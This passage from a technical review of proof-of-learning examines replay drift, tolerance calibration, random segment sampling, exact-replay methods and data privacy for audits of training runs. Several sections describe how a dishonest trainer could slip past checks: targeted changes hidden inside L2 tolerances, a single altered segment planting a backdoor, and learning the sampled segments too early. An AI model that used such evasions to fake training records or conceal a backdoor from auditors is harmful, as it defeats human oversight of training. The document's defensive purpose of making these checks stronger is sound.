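The entropy of a training run thus grows in proportion to its length, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise at each step could take two equally likely values (1 bit of entropy), ten steps would allow 1,024 paths and 78,000 steps would allow 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. Jia and colleagues infer that nobody can expect to retrace a long run exactly, even from the same start with the same batches. They also use the result to justify checking short segments, since each replay starts from logged weights, which resets the accumulated uncertainty to zero.

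### Where the theorem falls short

Entropy measures how many paths are possible, not how far apart they end. All 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ paths could end very close together, in which case a verifier could replay the whole run and still get a close match. The theorem is therefore as compatible with an error of 0.001 as with the measured 0.955.

A rough calculation shows how much drift independent noise could produce by simple accumulation. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of steps. The square root of 78,000 is about 279, and the largest single-step error for ResNet-20 was about 0.001, which gives

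279 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28

The measured error was more than three times that. The published 0.001 is rounded, but rounding alone can't explain the difference. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 0.56 against a measured 0.815, but the single-step figure is too uncertain for the comparison to show much.

What the calculation leaves out is feedback. Once the replayed weights differ slightly from the logged ones, the next gradient differs as well. If d is the difference between the two sets of weights, then for small d

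next d ≈ d − η × (curvature × d) + new noise

The curvature describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Positive curvature below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, shrinks the difference between the replayed and logged weights, while negative curvature or curvature above 2/η enlarges it. The same rounding error can therefore fade at one point in training and grow at another.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this feedback by removing the noise. They trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, changed one slightly, and trained both deterministically on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. They confirmed that the solutions differed by blending the two final networks in varying proportions and finding that the loss rose in between. Later in training,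 such small changes no longer had this effect. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing even one bit of the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

One early difference can thus produce the kind of drift that the theorem attributes to fresh noise at every step. Kwok and colleagues also found that the L2 distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in the simplest models of a chaotic system. A verifier therefore can't measure the error at k = 10 and use a standard growth curve to predict it at k = 1,000. The same interval may produce different errors at different points in the run.

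The assumption of identically distributed noise also looks doubtful. Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and compared the gradients at the replayed and logged endpoints. The differences were typically larger early in training than later. They measure z only indirectly, because the curvature affects how much a given error in the weights changes the gradient. Still, a drift that behaved the same way throughout training would be unlikely to produce this pattern. In SciCheck, about 3 per cent of honest runs of the cat-and-dog network failed the replay check, meaning that at least one segment had an error more than ten times the largest the verifier had seen in its own run.

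The theorem has a more basic problem when two machines are deterministic but of different types. Each machine rounds the same way every time, so there is no random noise and H(z) is zero. The theorem then predicts no growth in entropy, which is correct for each machine alone. But their results can still drift apart, because the machines round differently and training amplifies the difference. This error is systematic, so the verifier can't average it away by repeating the segment on the same machine.

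### Drift in language-model training

Srivastava and colleagues observed this kind of divergence when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare using three types of Nvidia GPU. They kept the software version, random seed and deterministic settings the same each time. The resulting models had perplexities (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) between 4.18 and 4.22. They did the same with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies between 89.9 and 90.7 per cent. Overall performance was similar, but individual predictions could be very different.

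On a single type of machine, researchers can now eliminate the drift. In language models, much of the difficulty comes from attention, the operation that relates each word to the others in a text, and especially from computing its gradients, which GPUs split among hundreds of processors. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the usual fast kernels reproduced their results exactly on at most 8 per cent of the input sizes tested. With a deterministic kernel, three runs of 2,000 steps from scratch ended with bit-identical weights. Their loss on held-out text was within the range for other kernels, and a training step for a billion-weight model took within 0.5 per cent of the usual time. Determinism therefore need not reduce speed and accuracy as it did for Jia and colleagues in 2021. *DASH* (2026), which describes another method for deterministic attention, notes that companies increasingly train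 this way as standard practice, partly because it helps them work out why a run went wrong.

Donaghy and colleagues went further and removed the differences in results between types of hardware. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in 80,957 steps. The run stopped and restarted several times, and they used hashes to compare the repeated steps with the originals. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the published bits. This required specially written arithmetic and about five times as much computing as an optimized PyTorch run.

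Open-1B is a counterexample to the broader conclusion that long training runs can't be repeated exactly. It is consistent with the theorem, which predicts no growth in entropy when there is no noise, but it shows that the noise is an engineering choice rather than a fixed property of training. Many trainers still produce logs with ordinary software, and a verifier replaying those logs on different hardware has to expect some error and measure it for the specific model, interval and machines.

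## Setting the tolerance

A training run passes verification if its measured error is within the tolerance. The verifier has to set the tolerance loose enough that honest trainers don't fail because their chips round differently, but tight enough that a trainer can't alter the run and still pass.

The risk to honest trainers grows with the number of segments. Suppose an honest segment fails with probability f, failures are independent, and the verifier rejects the log if any of q segments fails. Then

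chance of rejecting an honest log = 1 − (1 − f)^q

If the false-rejection rate for one segment, f, is 1 per cent and the verifier replays 25 segments, 22 per cent of honest logs fail. For only 1 per cent to fail, f has to be about 0.04 per cent.

According to Jia and colleagues, the right tolerance depends on the hardware, the architecture, the dataset, the checkpointing interval and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier therefore has to calibrate it before the check begins.

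### Between the honest error and the reference distance

The 2021 rule gives a range:

largest honest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

The upper limit is the typical gap between independently trained models.

In the 2021 experiment with ResNet-20, the gap between the two limits depended almost entirely on the segment length. Any tolerance within a thousandfold range satisfied the rule for single steps, but the two limits nearly coincided for a replay of the whole run.

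The verifier still has to choose where in the range to put δ. The lower end is safer, because any tolerance above the honest error leaves room for undetected changes. But the verifier needs some margin above the largest error seen so far. If it replays 90 honest segments and sets δ to the largest error, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the next ten honest segments will exceed δ, since the largest error among 100 similar segments is equally likely to come from any of them.

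Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. This is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to drift, which usually grows with the length of the segment while the size of one update doesn't. For a one-step segment, this tolerance is about as large as the whole movement being checked. For a long segment, it may be smaller than the drift from replaying an honest run.

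They also suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges for δ. This would stop a verifier from adjusting the limit after seeing the result, which matters in a dispute. But a number in a statute would have to vary with everything on the list above, and the next generation of chips could make it obsolete. It would probably be easier for the law to set the calibration method and the maximum false rejection rate.

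The calibration also has to match how the trainer saves the log. Jia and colleagues point out that trainers can halve the storage by saving checkpoints with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This rounds every saved weight, so a tolerance calibrated on 32-bit checkpoints may be too tight for 16-bit ones.

### Error relative to the segment's movement

SciCheck needs no reference distance, because its error e is relative to the segment's own movement. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance to the larger of two numbers:

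δ = max(10 × largest e in the verifier's own honest replays, 0.0001)

The verifier gets the honest replays from its own reference run. The tolerance has a floor of 0.0001 because some networks replay almost perfectly. Without the floor, a verifier whose own replays matched exactly would set the tolerance to zero and reject a trainer over a single rounding error.

Under this rule, no honest runs failed for two of the three kinds of network that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a plain multilayer network and an autoencoder. For the third, a convolutional network that classifies cats and dogs, 3 per cent of honest runs failed despite tolerances as high as 0.84.

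Three of those false rejections came from the middle-sized version of the network. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated that experiment twice, with the same seeds for the trainers but new reference runs for the verifiers, no honest run failed the replay check. The most likely explanation is that one verifier's reference run happened to drift unusually little, which made its tolerance too tight for everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues recommend calibrating on several reference runs instead of one.

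Other verifiers' tolerances were too loose. In one case, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although the trainer had computed only the first 35 of its 50 steps.

It may seem odd that leaving out 30 per cent of the steps produced an error of 58 per cent. Successive steps partly cancel, so the distance covered grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the steps pointed in random directions, it would grow with the square root, and the missing steps would account for

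√(15 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.55

of the total, which is close to the measured figure. By the same estimate, a verifier who wants to notice one missing step in fifty needs a tolerance below √(1 ÷ 50), or about 0.14. Some of the tolerances for the convolutional network were well below that and others far above it.

Multiplying the largest honest e by ten makes the check loosest where replays are noisiest. If that e reached 0.1, the tolerance would be 1, and a pass would no longer be evidence that anyone ran the segment. SciCheck sets a minimum tolerance but no maximum. A verifier who uses this rule should add a maximum, and shorten the segments if the calibrated tolerance exceeds it.

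### Percentiles of gradient differences

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. After a replay the verifier has two versions of the segment's end weights, its own and the logged ones. It computes the gradient at both, using the same batch, and subtracts one from the other. For small differences,

gradient difference ≈ curvature × weight difference

so a gap between the weights counts for more in directions where the slope of the loss changes quickly. The drawback is that it counts for little where the slope barely changes. Su and colleagues accept this and aim to catch only deviations that show up in the gradient.

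Percentiles also show how the differences are spread across the weights, instead of combining them into one distance. In a model with four weights, differences of 0, 0, 0 and 2 have the same L2 norm, 2, as differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1. But the median is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a verifier who looks at percentiles can tell them apart.

The calibration goes as follows:

1. Train honestly for a few segments, for example five, and save the checkpoints.
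2. Replay each segment on every available type of GPU. Su and colleagues used ten.
3. For each trained weight, take the largest gradient difference found in any replay.
4. Sort these values and read off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
5. Do the same for relative differences, dividing each difference by the larger of the two gradients.
6. Multiply all the percentiles by a safety factor of 3.

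For the absolute differences, the limit at percentile p is therefore

B(p) = 3 × p-th percentile over all weights of (largest honest difference for that weight)

A segment passes only if its own differences stay within the limit at every percentile, in both absolute and relative terms. The verifier can compute these percentiles from a random sample of the weights. Using all of the roughly 25 million trained weights took 7.3 seconds, while a sample of 200,000 took 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same limits.

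All of these limits come from measurements. A verifier could instead derive them from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, which cap the error of each operation. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on four types of GPU in *TAO*, a system for checking the outputs of finished models. For language models and other transformers, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The theoretical limits have to allow for every rounding error going in the same direction, whereas real errors mostly cancel. In a sum of 10,000 terms, that alone can make a hundredfold difference. These tests covered only single operations in finished models. The gap would probably be even wider in training, because each step builds on the last.

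#### How often OVIG rejects honest work

Su and colleagues first tested the limits without the safety factor. In each of seven set-ups, covering two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, they calibrated on the first 100 steps of a run and checked each of the next 3,000 steps as a separate segment. The highest false rejection rate was 0.433 per cent, or 13 steps in 3,000.

Next they added the safety factor and reused the limits on jobs that differed from the calibration run. Changing the layers being trained or the maximum text length led to at most 1 false rejection in 1,000, and changing the verifier's GPU led to none.

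Changing the dataset had a larger effect. Limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments (1.1 per cent) from a run on general instructions, though limits calibrated on general instructions rejected none from a run on mathematics problems. So limits from the wrong dataset, even with a threefold margin, rejected more honest segments than limits from the right dataset with no margin. At that rate, a check of 25 segments would fail about 24 per cent of honest logs.

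Those segments were only one step long. In separate tests with the safety factor and segments of up to 4,000 steps, Su and colleagues found no false rejections among 800 honest segments for each model and segment length. That is encouraging, but the true false-rejection rate per segment could still be almost 0.4 per cent, in which case a check of 25 segments would fail about 9 per cent of honest logs.

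The limits also depend on very few observations when segments are long. Su and colleagues recalculated them leaving out one calibration segment at a time. For one-step segments, this changed the absolute limits they examined by about 10 per cent at most. For 200-step segments, it changed a relative limit by up to 83 per cent with ten calibration segments, and by up to 55 per cent with 80. They argue that the limits settle once the calibration includes the early part of training, when honest differences tend to be largest. If so, one early segment can determine much of the tolerance.

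### What fits inside the tolerance as segments lengthen

Longer segments save storage, but honest replays drift further, so the verifier needs a larger error tolerance. Su and colleagues tested how much harm a dishonest trainer could do within that tolerance by altering training to change particular predictions and counting how often those predictions changed. They compared OVIG with a check of the L2 distance between weights, the usual measure in proof-of-learning.

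| Share of targeted changes that succeeded | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language), L2 check | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| BERT-large (language), L2 check | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 (images), L2 check | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, OVIG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Qwen3-4B, the L2 check worked as well as OVIG when segments were one step long, but it was useless at 2,000 steps. Segment length mattered much less for BERT-large. On ResNet-152, the L2 check failed more than half the time even with one-step segments, so shortening the segments wouldn't have been enough to fix it.

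An L2 tolerance limits only the overall size of the difference between the replayed weights and the recorded ones. In an honest run, that difference is spread over millions of weights, but a dishonest trainer can concentrate it in the few changes that matter most. OVIG's percentiles also limit how the difference is distributed across the weights, which is probably why OVIG did better.

Su and colleagues built their own L2 check for this comparison rather than reproducing the full 2021 scheme. They set its tolerance to the largest distance between honest replays, with no safety factor, while OVIG's limits included a factor of 3, which favored the L2 check. But they trained only part of the model, and they didn't test SciCheck's approach of measuring error relative to the segment's movement. They also replayed honest training of about a billion of Qwen3-4B's weights, and the differences stayed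 within OVIG's limits. This supports the claim about honest trainers at that scale, but not the claim about dishonest ones.

The results still weaken the idea that any tolerance between the honest error and the reference distance is adequate. The L2 tolerances in this test were as tight as they could be without rejecting honest replays, but targeted changes stayed within them.

### Removing the tolerance with exact replay

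A verifier who can replay segments exactly and compare hashes doesn't need a tolerance. Drift then can't cause false rejections, and a dishonest trainer has no margin to exploit, but making replay exact slows training.

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the verifier compute each layer of the network with 64-bit numbers and round the result to 32 bits. Two chips usually disagree only in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes the difference. But when a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and the verifier copies them in these close cases.

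This gave identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types, whether they trained ResNet-50 from scratch or fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. Almost all of it was unnecessary, because the verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, but Srivastava and colleagues have no reliable way to predict which entries a verifier will need. When they rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, the verifier had nothing to correct.

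Copying the trainer's rounding decisions also lets the trainer influence how a few numbers round, though only those already close to a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could use this to produce a model the client would reject, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

Gensyn objects that differences between chips aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. Its own library, RepOps, fixes the order of the additions instead. Every entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so a chip can still work on many entries at once if it adds the terms of each in a set order. RepOps needs no rounding log, but training a language model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer with it on a large data-centre GPU and 374 per cent longer on a small one. The 2025 version supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per party, which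 rules out most large training runs.

Others, including Donaghy and colleagues with Open-1B, have since gone past those limits. *CertiSum* (2026) describes identical training with a 4-bit number format across different platforms and different ways of dividing the work among chips. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made the training software for a leading model deterministic from end to end. Determinism on one type of chip is enough for exact replay if the verifier can get the same chips and software. The same paper reports that fixing the order of additions reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent in one case, where developers did it for running language models.

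Su and colleagues estimate that exact replay with rounding logs has 4.75 times the verification overhead of OVIG and needs about 1,149 times the storage and data transfer. The estimate is for OVIG's own setting, in which the trainer updates a small part of a large model and saves it once every 2,000 steps. This setting is about as unfavourable to rounding logs as possible, because a log has to cover the whole model's computation at every step, however few weights change. The estimate doesn't apply to RepOps, which keeps no rounding log.

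Srivastava and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about storage. By their count, a proof-of-learning for GPT-2 takes 140 times as much space as their rounding log, but they assume that the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step. If checkpoints are more than about 140 steps apart, the proof-of-learning is smaller than the log.

Exact replay is also more likely to fail because of an honest mistake. Using a different library version may add only slightly to the reproduction error in an ordinary check, but it can make every hash comparison fail.

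### A calibration procedure

A verifier can combine the three methods as follows.

1. Decide on the error measure, the number of segments to replay and the highest acceptable chance of rejecting an honest log. Work out the rate this allows for each segment, using the formula at the start of the section.
2. Train at least two or three reference runs with the trainer's recipe, data, checkpointing interval, number format and software versions. If a full run is too expensive, cover the early steps and every change in the learning rate.
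3. Replay segments from all parts of these runs on every type of chip that either party might use. Include cases where the log comes from one type and the replay from another.
4. Set aside some of the honest segments, preferably a whole run, and calculate the tolerance from the rest. Multiply the largest error by a margin. Su and colleagues use 3 and Nguyen and colleagues use 10.
5. Count how many of the segments set aside fail. As a rule of thumb, if none of n segments fails, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 honest segments.
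6. Replay some segments with deliberate faults, such as a missing batch, a wrong learning rate or lower precision than agreed. They should miss the tolerance by a wide margin. In OVIG's tests, faults of this general kind typically exceeded the limits by a factor of 700 or more.
7. If the faults pass, shorten the segments, change the error measure or switch to exact replay. Su and colleagues recommend the longest segment for which both the false-rejection rate and the largest undetected change are acceptable.
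8. Publish the tolerance and the calibration data before anyone draws the segments to be checked.

Whoever calibrates the tolerance can also bias the result. A trainer would benefit from a loose tolerance, while a rival in an ownership dispute would benefit from a tight one. Su and colleagues assume honest calibration and let the committee that checks the training also check the calibration.

Several signs suggest that a calibration has gone wrong:

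- The tolerance is close to the reference distance, or close to 1 when the verifier measures error relative to movement.
- Leaving out one calibration segment changes the tolerance a great deal.
- Every calibration error is exactly zero. The verifier has probably replayed the segments on the machine that produced them, which reveals nothing about other hardware.
- Honest segments from late in training have larger errors than the ones used for calibration.
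- False rejections are concentrated on one type of chip, one verifier's reference run or one software version.
- Failures are concentrated just after changes in the learning rate, or the error is already large after the first replayed step. The log is then more likely to have a missing optimizer state or a wrong setting than unusual drift.
- The verifier's own repeated replays agree with each other but not with the log. This points to a consistent difference in hardware, software or settings, or to a false log, and a larger margin would only hide it.
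- Someone proposes raising the tolerance after a segment has failed. The verifier should instead repeat the calibration with new honest runs, leaving the disputed segment out.

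## Choosing segments and replaying them

A verifier with a complete log and a calibrated tolerance still has to choose which segments to replay. How it chooses them determines what it can conclude if every replay passes.

### The 2021 verification algorithm

Jia and colleagues give the verifier a budget of Q segments per epoch. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Check the trainer's signature on the encrypted log, then decrypt the log with the verifier's private key.
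2. Check the starting weights, either with the statistical test for fresh random weights or through the earlier model's log. Reject the log if this check fails.
3. Go through the checkpoints of the first epoch and compute the distance from each one to the next. This is the size of the update that the trainer claims for that segment.
4. Sort the segments by update size and take the Q largest.
5. For each of these, fetch the training examples that the log lists and compare their hashes with the logged ones.
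6. Load the checkpoint at the start of the segment and run k training steps with the logged batches and settings.
7. Measure the distance between the result and the next logged checkpoint. If it exceeds the tolerance δ, reject the log and stop.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for each later epoch. Accept the log if no segment fails.

Ranking segments by update size takes little compute, because it only requires subtracting saved weights. Suppose the trainer in the 2021 experiments had saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. Each epoch of 390 steps would contain 39 segments, and with Q = 1 the verifier would replay the one with the largest update. Over 200 epochs, the verifier would replay 200 segments, or 2,000 of the 78,000 steps. If the trainer had saved only one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch would be a single segment, and even Q = 1 would mean repeating the whole run.

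The algorithm as printed omits two checks that an implementation should add. It checks the data hash for only the first batch of each segment, although the log contains a hash for every batch. It also verifies each epoch when the next one begins, so it never verifies the last epoch, which produces the finished model. The verifier should run the check once more after the final step.

### Largest updates first

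Updates in an honest training run tend to be small because a step that moves the weights too far overshoots, so Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest ones. They also expected the errors in a log made with little compute to be easiest to detect where the weights move furthest. A verifier with limited compute would therefore do best to start with the largest updates.

The rule works well against a false join, meaning two consecutive sets of weights that don't belong to the same run. Suppose the trainer saved every step and the log contains one false join among 78,000 steps. If the verifier draws 200 steps at random, its chance of finding the join is

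200 ÷ 78,000 = 1/390

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the join, a verifier choosing steps at random would have to replay 95 per cent of the run. But when Jia and colleagues tested this, the jump in weights at the join was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any one-step update in honest training. Checking the largest update in each epoch, which also takes 200 steps, would have found it.

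Because the rule is fixed and public, a trainer could anticipate it. Jia and colleagues knew this and proposed also checking some randomly chosen segments. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the objection to any fixed definition of a suspicious segment.

A verifier could also keep its rules secret. Shavit points out that the trainer has to commit to the log without knowing how the verifier will test it. The verifier can therefore build a private collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Secrecy would suit a treaty inspector better than a court, where both sides normally expect to examine the method.

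Even if nobody exploits the rule, the largest updates are not a representative sample, so the verifier can't use them to estimate how many of the remaining segments are genuine.

### Random draws after commitment

Random draws do allow such an estimate. Suppose the trainer never computed a share s of the segments, and every uncomputed segment fails when the verifier replays it. A single random draw lands on a computed segment with probability 1 − s. The log passes only if all n draws do so:

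chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)^n

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^n

These would be equalities if the verifier could draw the same segment twice. It never does, so each computed segment it draws leaves a smaller share of computed ones among the rest, and the chance of detection is slightly higher.

To have a 95 per cent chance of rejecting a log with a tenth of its segments uncomputed, the verifier needs

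0.9^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

so it draws 29 segments. Other shares work the same way:

| Share never computed | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 29 draws are enough whether the log has 300 segments or 300,000. But detecting a small share of invalid segments takes many draws, and every extra draw is another chance to reject an honest trainer. If honest segments fail 0.1 per cent of the time, the verifier rejects about 3 per cent of honest logs with 29 draws and 26 per cent with 299.

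A log with at least a tenth of its segments uncomputed would fail a test of 29 draws at least 95 per cent of the time. Passing doesn't make a log 95 per cent likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on how common logs with so many uncomputed segments are.

The formula holds only if the trainer can't predict the draws. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues take the randomness from a value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Su and colleagues hash together the Merkle root of the finished model, the root of the checkpoints, and a random value that becomes public only later. The roots tie the draw to one log, and the random value prevents the trainer from computing the draw in advance.

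Zhao and colleagues have a trusted verifier draw the segments using its own secret randomness. When there are several verifiers, each announces a random number, and the numbers together determine the draw. The last verifier to announce could choose its number to influence the draw, so the verifiers should first publish hashes of their numbers. A public source of randomness is better for disputes, because anyone can recompute the draw to confirm that the verifier didn't pick the segments in its own favor.

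After the draw, the trainer has to hand over the chosen segments, and a missing segment should count as a failure. Shavit compares refusing to cooperate here to refusing in a financial audit, where the refusal is itself a sign of guilt.

### SciCheck's results against the bound

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on runs in which the trainer had skipped 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the steps. The verifier drew ten segments from each. For each kind of network and each share, they tested 45 runs:

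| Share skipped | Bound on passing, (1 − s)^10 | Multilayer network | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the results are close to the bound. The exception is the convolutional network that classifies cats and dogs, where 22 of the 45 runs with a tenth of the training skipped passed. One passed because the tolerance was loose enough to accept a partly computed segment. In the other 21, none of the ten draws landed on a skipped segment. The exact chance of that is 30 per cent for a run of 83 segments, so Nguyen and colleagues could have expected 13 or 14 such runs. If the draws were independent, 21 or more would happen only about once in a hundred experiments of this size. Chance is still the most likely explanation, particularly since this is one of nine results.

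The formula also assumes that every uncomputed segment fails when replayed. This was true in these tests because wholly uncomputed segments had an error of 1 and the loosest tolerance was 0.84. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs designed to pass replay, so their results are good evidence for the sampling arithmetic but much weaker evidence that a replay would expose a trainer who designed such a log.

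### What random draws miss

A trainer who tampers with every step is easy to catch because replaying any segment can expose the tampering. SciCheck rejected all 810 runs in which Nguyen and colleagues had corrupted the gradients or the training data throughout.

A single altered segment is much harder to find. The verifier catches it only by drawing it, which has probability

n ÷ number of segments in the run

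With ten draws, the chance of picking a given segment was 12 per cent for the cat-and-dog network, which had 83 segments, and 1.5 per cent for the multilayer network, which had about 660. The chance rises only in proportion to the number of draws, so 29 draws would raise it to 35 per cent for the first network and about 4 per cent for the second.

How much this matters depends on what the trainer wants. A trainer who wants to save much computation has to skip a large part of the run, which makes detection likely, but one who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one segment.

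Checking very few segments may be enough to deter a trainer who only wants to save money. Suppose a customer checks one segment chosen at random and pays only if it passes. A trainer who skips a share s of the work saves s × cost but loses the payment with probability s, for an average loss of s × payment. Skipping work therefore loses money on average if the payment is larger than the cost of training.

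Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result for trainers who compete to finish first, where skipping work also improves their chance of winning. Without a penalty for cheating, the number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of segments. For 1,000 segments and a reward of twice the training cost, their formula gives 16 draws, unless winning depends heavily on speed. If cheaters also pay a fine comparable to the reward, the required number of draws no longer depends on the length of the run.

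These results don't cover a trainer who gains something else from the altered model. Su and colleagues account for such gains by making the provider put down a deposit, which it loses if any segment fails the check. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the deposit has to be. In their example it is about $2,436 if the auditors check 1 per cent of the segments and $493 if they check 5 per cent. Neither deposit would deter a provider if a working backdoor were worth far more to it.

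A verifier can split the segments it replays between those with the largest updates and those chosen at random. Checking the largest updates would catch conspicuous jumps, and checking random segments would limit how much of the run could be missing. A single altered segment with an update of ordinary size would probably still go undetected.

### When to reveal the draws

The trainer must not learn any of the draws before committing to the whole run. SciCheck, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, doesn't fully meet this condition. To save storage, the trainer commits to one epoch at a time, learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier will check, and deletes the others. Because the total number of draws is fixed, once all ten have appeared the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

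The average number of segments left after the last draw is

(N − n) ÷ (n + 1)

where N is the number of segments in the run. For the cat-and-dog network this is 73 ÷ 11, or between six and seven segments, about 8 per cent of the run. The detection formula doesn't apply to that part at all. Nguyen and colleagues point out the problem themselves. It didn't affect their experiments, because their simulated trainers took no notice of the draws.

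The simplest solution is to draw segments only after the trainer has committed to the last checkpoint. The trainer then has to keep every checkpoint until the end, which for this network takes 292 megabytes instead of 60.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest another solution that keeps the storage saving. After each epoch's commitment, the verifier decides separately for every segment whether to check it, with probability n/N, so the trainer can't learn anything about later draws from earlier ones. The number of checks varies from run to run, usually between 7 and 13 when the average is 10. The chance of detection falls only slightly. A cat-and-dog run with a tenth of its steps skipped would go undetected with a probability of about 31 per cent instead of 30.

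### Getting the verifier to do the replay

The calculations so far assume that the verifier replays the segments it draws. Zhao and colleagues consider verifiers who work for payment and would rather avoid the effort. If the check deters all cheating, a verifier can skip the computation and correctly approve every log. But then the check no longer deters anyone. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments gives both sides a reason to be honest if the verifier reports only "pass" or "fail".

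Their solution is to hide flags in the log for the verifier to find. The trainer secretly selects some segments as flags, 20 per cent in their experiments, and trains each with one of two alternative random seeds. This is still genuine training, with the data in a different order. The trainer commits to the list of flags before the check begins. A verifier who replays a flagged segment with the standard seed gets a mismatch and has to replay it again to find out which alternative the trainer used. The verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies and pays a penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing loses money.

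Flags make detection harder, because an uncomputed segment has a 50% chance of being mistaken for a flag. The chance of detection becomes about 1 − (1 − s/2)^n, and the verifier needs 59 draws instead of 29 in the case above. Zhao and colleagues also use five verifiers and settle disagreements by majority vote. Flags and voting make sense in a marketplace of strangers, but they are probably unnecessary for a court's expert, who has a reputation to lose.

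### How much training data the verifier sees

To replay a segment, the verifier needs the examples the trainer used in it. By the disclosure formula given earlier, checking a share p of the steps in each of E epochs reveals 1 − (1 − p)^E of the dataset. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, p is Qk/S, where S is the number of steps per epoch. With Q = 1, k = 10 and S = 390, p is 2.6 per cent, and the share revealed grows with the number of epochs:

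| Epochs | Share of the dataset revealed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 50 | 73% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

If a run uses each example only once, the share of the data revealed is no larger than the share of steps checked. This favours large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times. But 2.6 per cent of a very large dataset may still be more than its owner wants to hand over. For Open-1B, which was trained on 400 billion tokens, it would be about 10 billion.

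Random draws usually reveal less, because the verifier doesn't have to check every epoch. In the 200-epoch run, 29 random segments of ten steps would reveal about 53 per cent of the images. Shorter segments would reveal even less without weakening the check, since the chance of detection depends on the number of segments and not on their length. With one-step segments, 29 draws would reveal only 7 per cent, but the trainer would have to save a checkpoint at every step. Long segments and a small dataset reveal more. Ten draws from the cat-and-dog run cover 12 per cent of the training steps but about 97 per cent of the images.

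The verifier sees the model as well as the data. It needs every saved checkpoint to rank the updates in the 2021 scheme, but if it chooses segments at random, it needs only the checkpoints at the start and end of each one.

### Options for private data

A trainer with confidential data has several ways to limit the disclosure:

- **Wait until someone asks.** With lazy verification, the trainer keeps the data until a dispute arises, and most logs may never need checking. Once a check begins, though, the formula above applies in full.
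- **Choose a verifier both sides trust.** A court's expert could replay the segments under a duty of confidentiality. This is less practical in Su and colleagues' system, where every member of a committee replays the chosen segments. They state that it offers no data privacy during an audit.
- **Compute on hidden data.** Jia and colleagues suggest secure multi-party computation, in which the trainer and verifier carry out a calculation together without showing each other their inputs. This requires extra computation, and they did not test it for replay.
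- **Replay on the trainer's machines.** Liu and Sharma's checking program works this way, so the data never leaves, provided the verifier is willing to trust the program.
- **Use a shared, isolated cluster.** Shavit proposed this in 2023 for governments and AI developers. The trainer first gives the verifier only hashes of the log. Later it loads the actual data, settings and checkpoints into a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and replays the segments, and only the result comes out.

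The isolated cluster protects the data without slowing the replay, but somebody has to build it and keep it compatible with the trainer's hardware and software, which Shavit expects to be quite challenging. To reduce the cluster's work, he suggests that the verifier could ask the trainer to recompute additional checkpoints from within a segment, using the trainer's own data centre. The cluster would still have to confirm some of these checkpoints, but it might not need to be equipped for large-scale training.

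## What logging and checking cost

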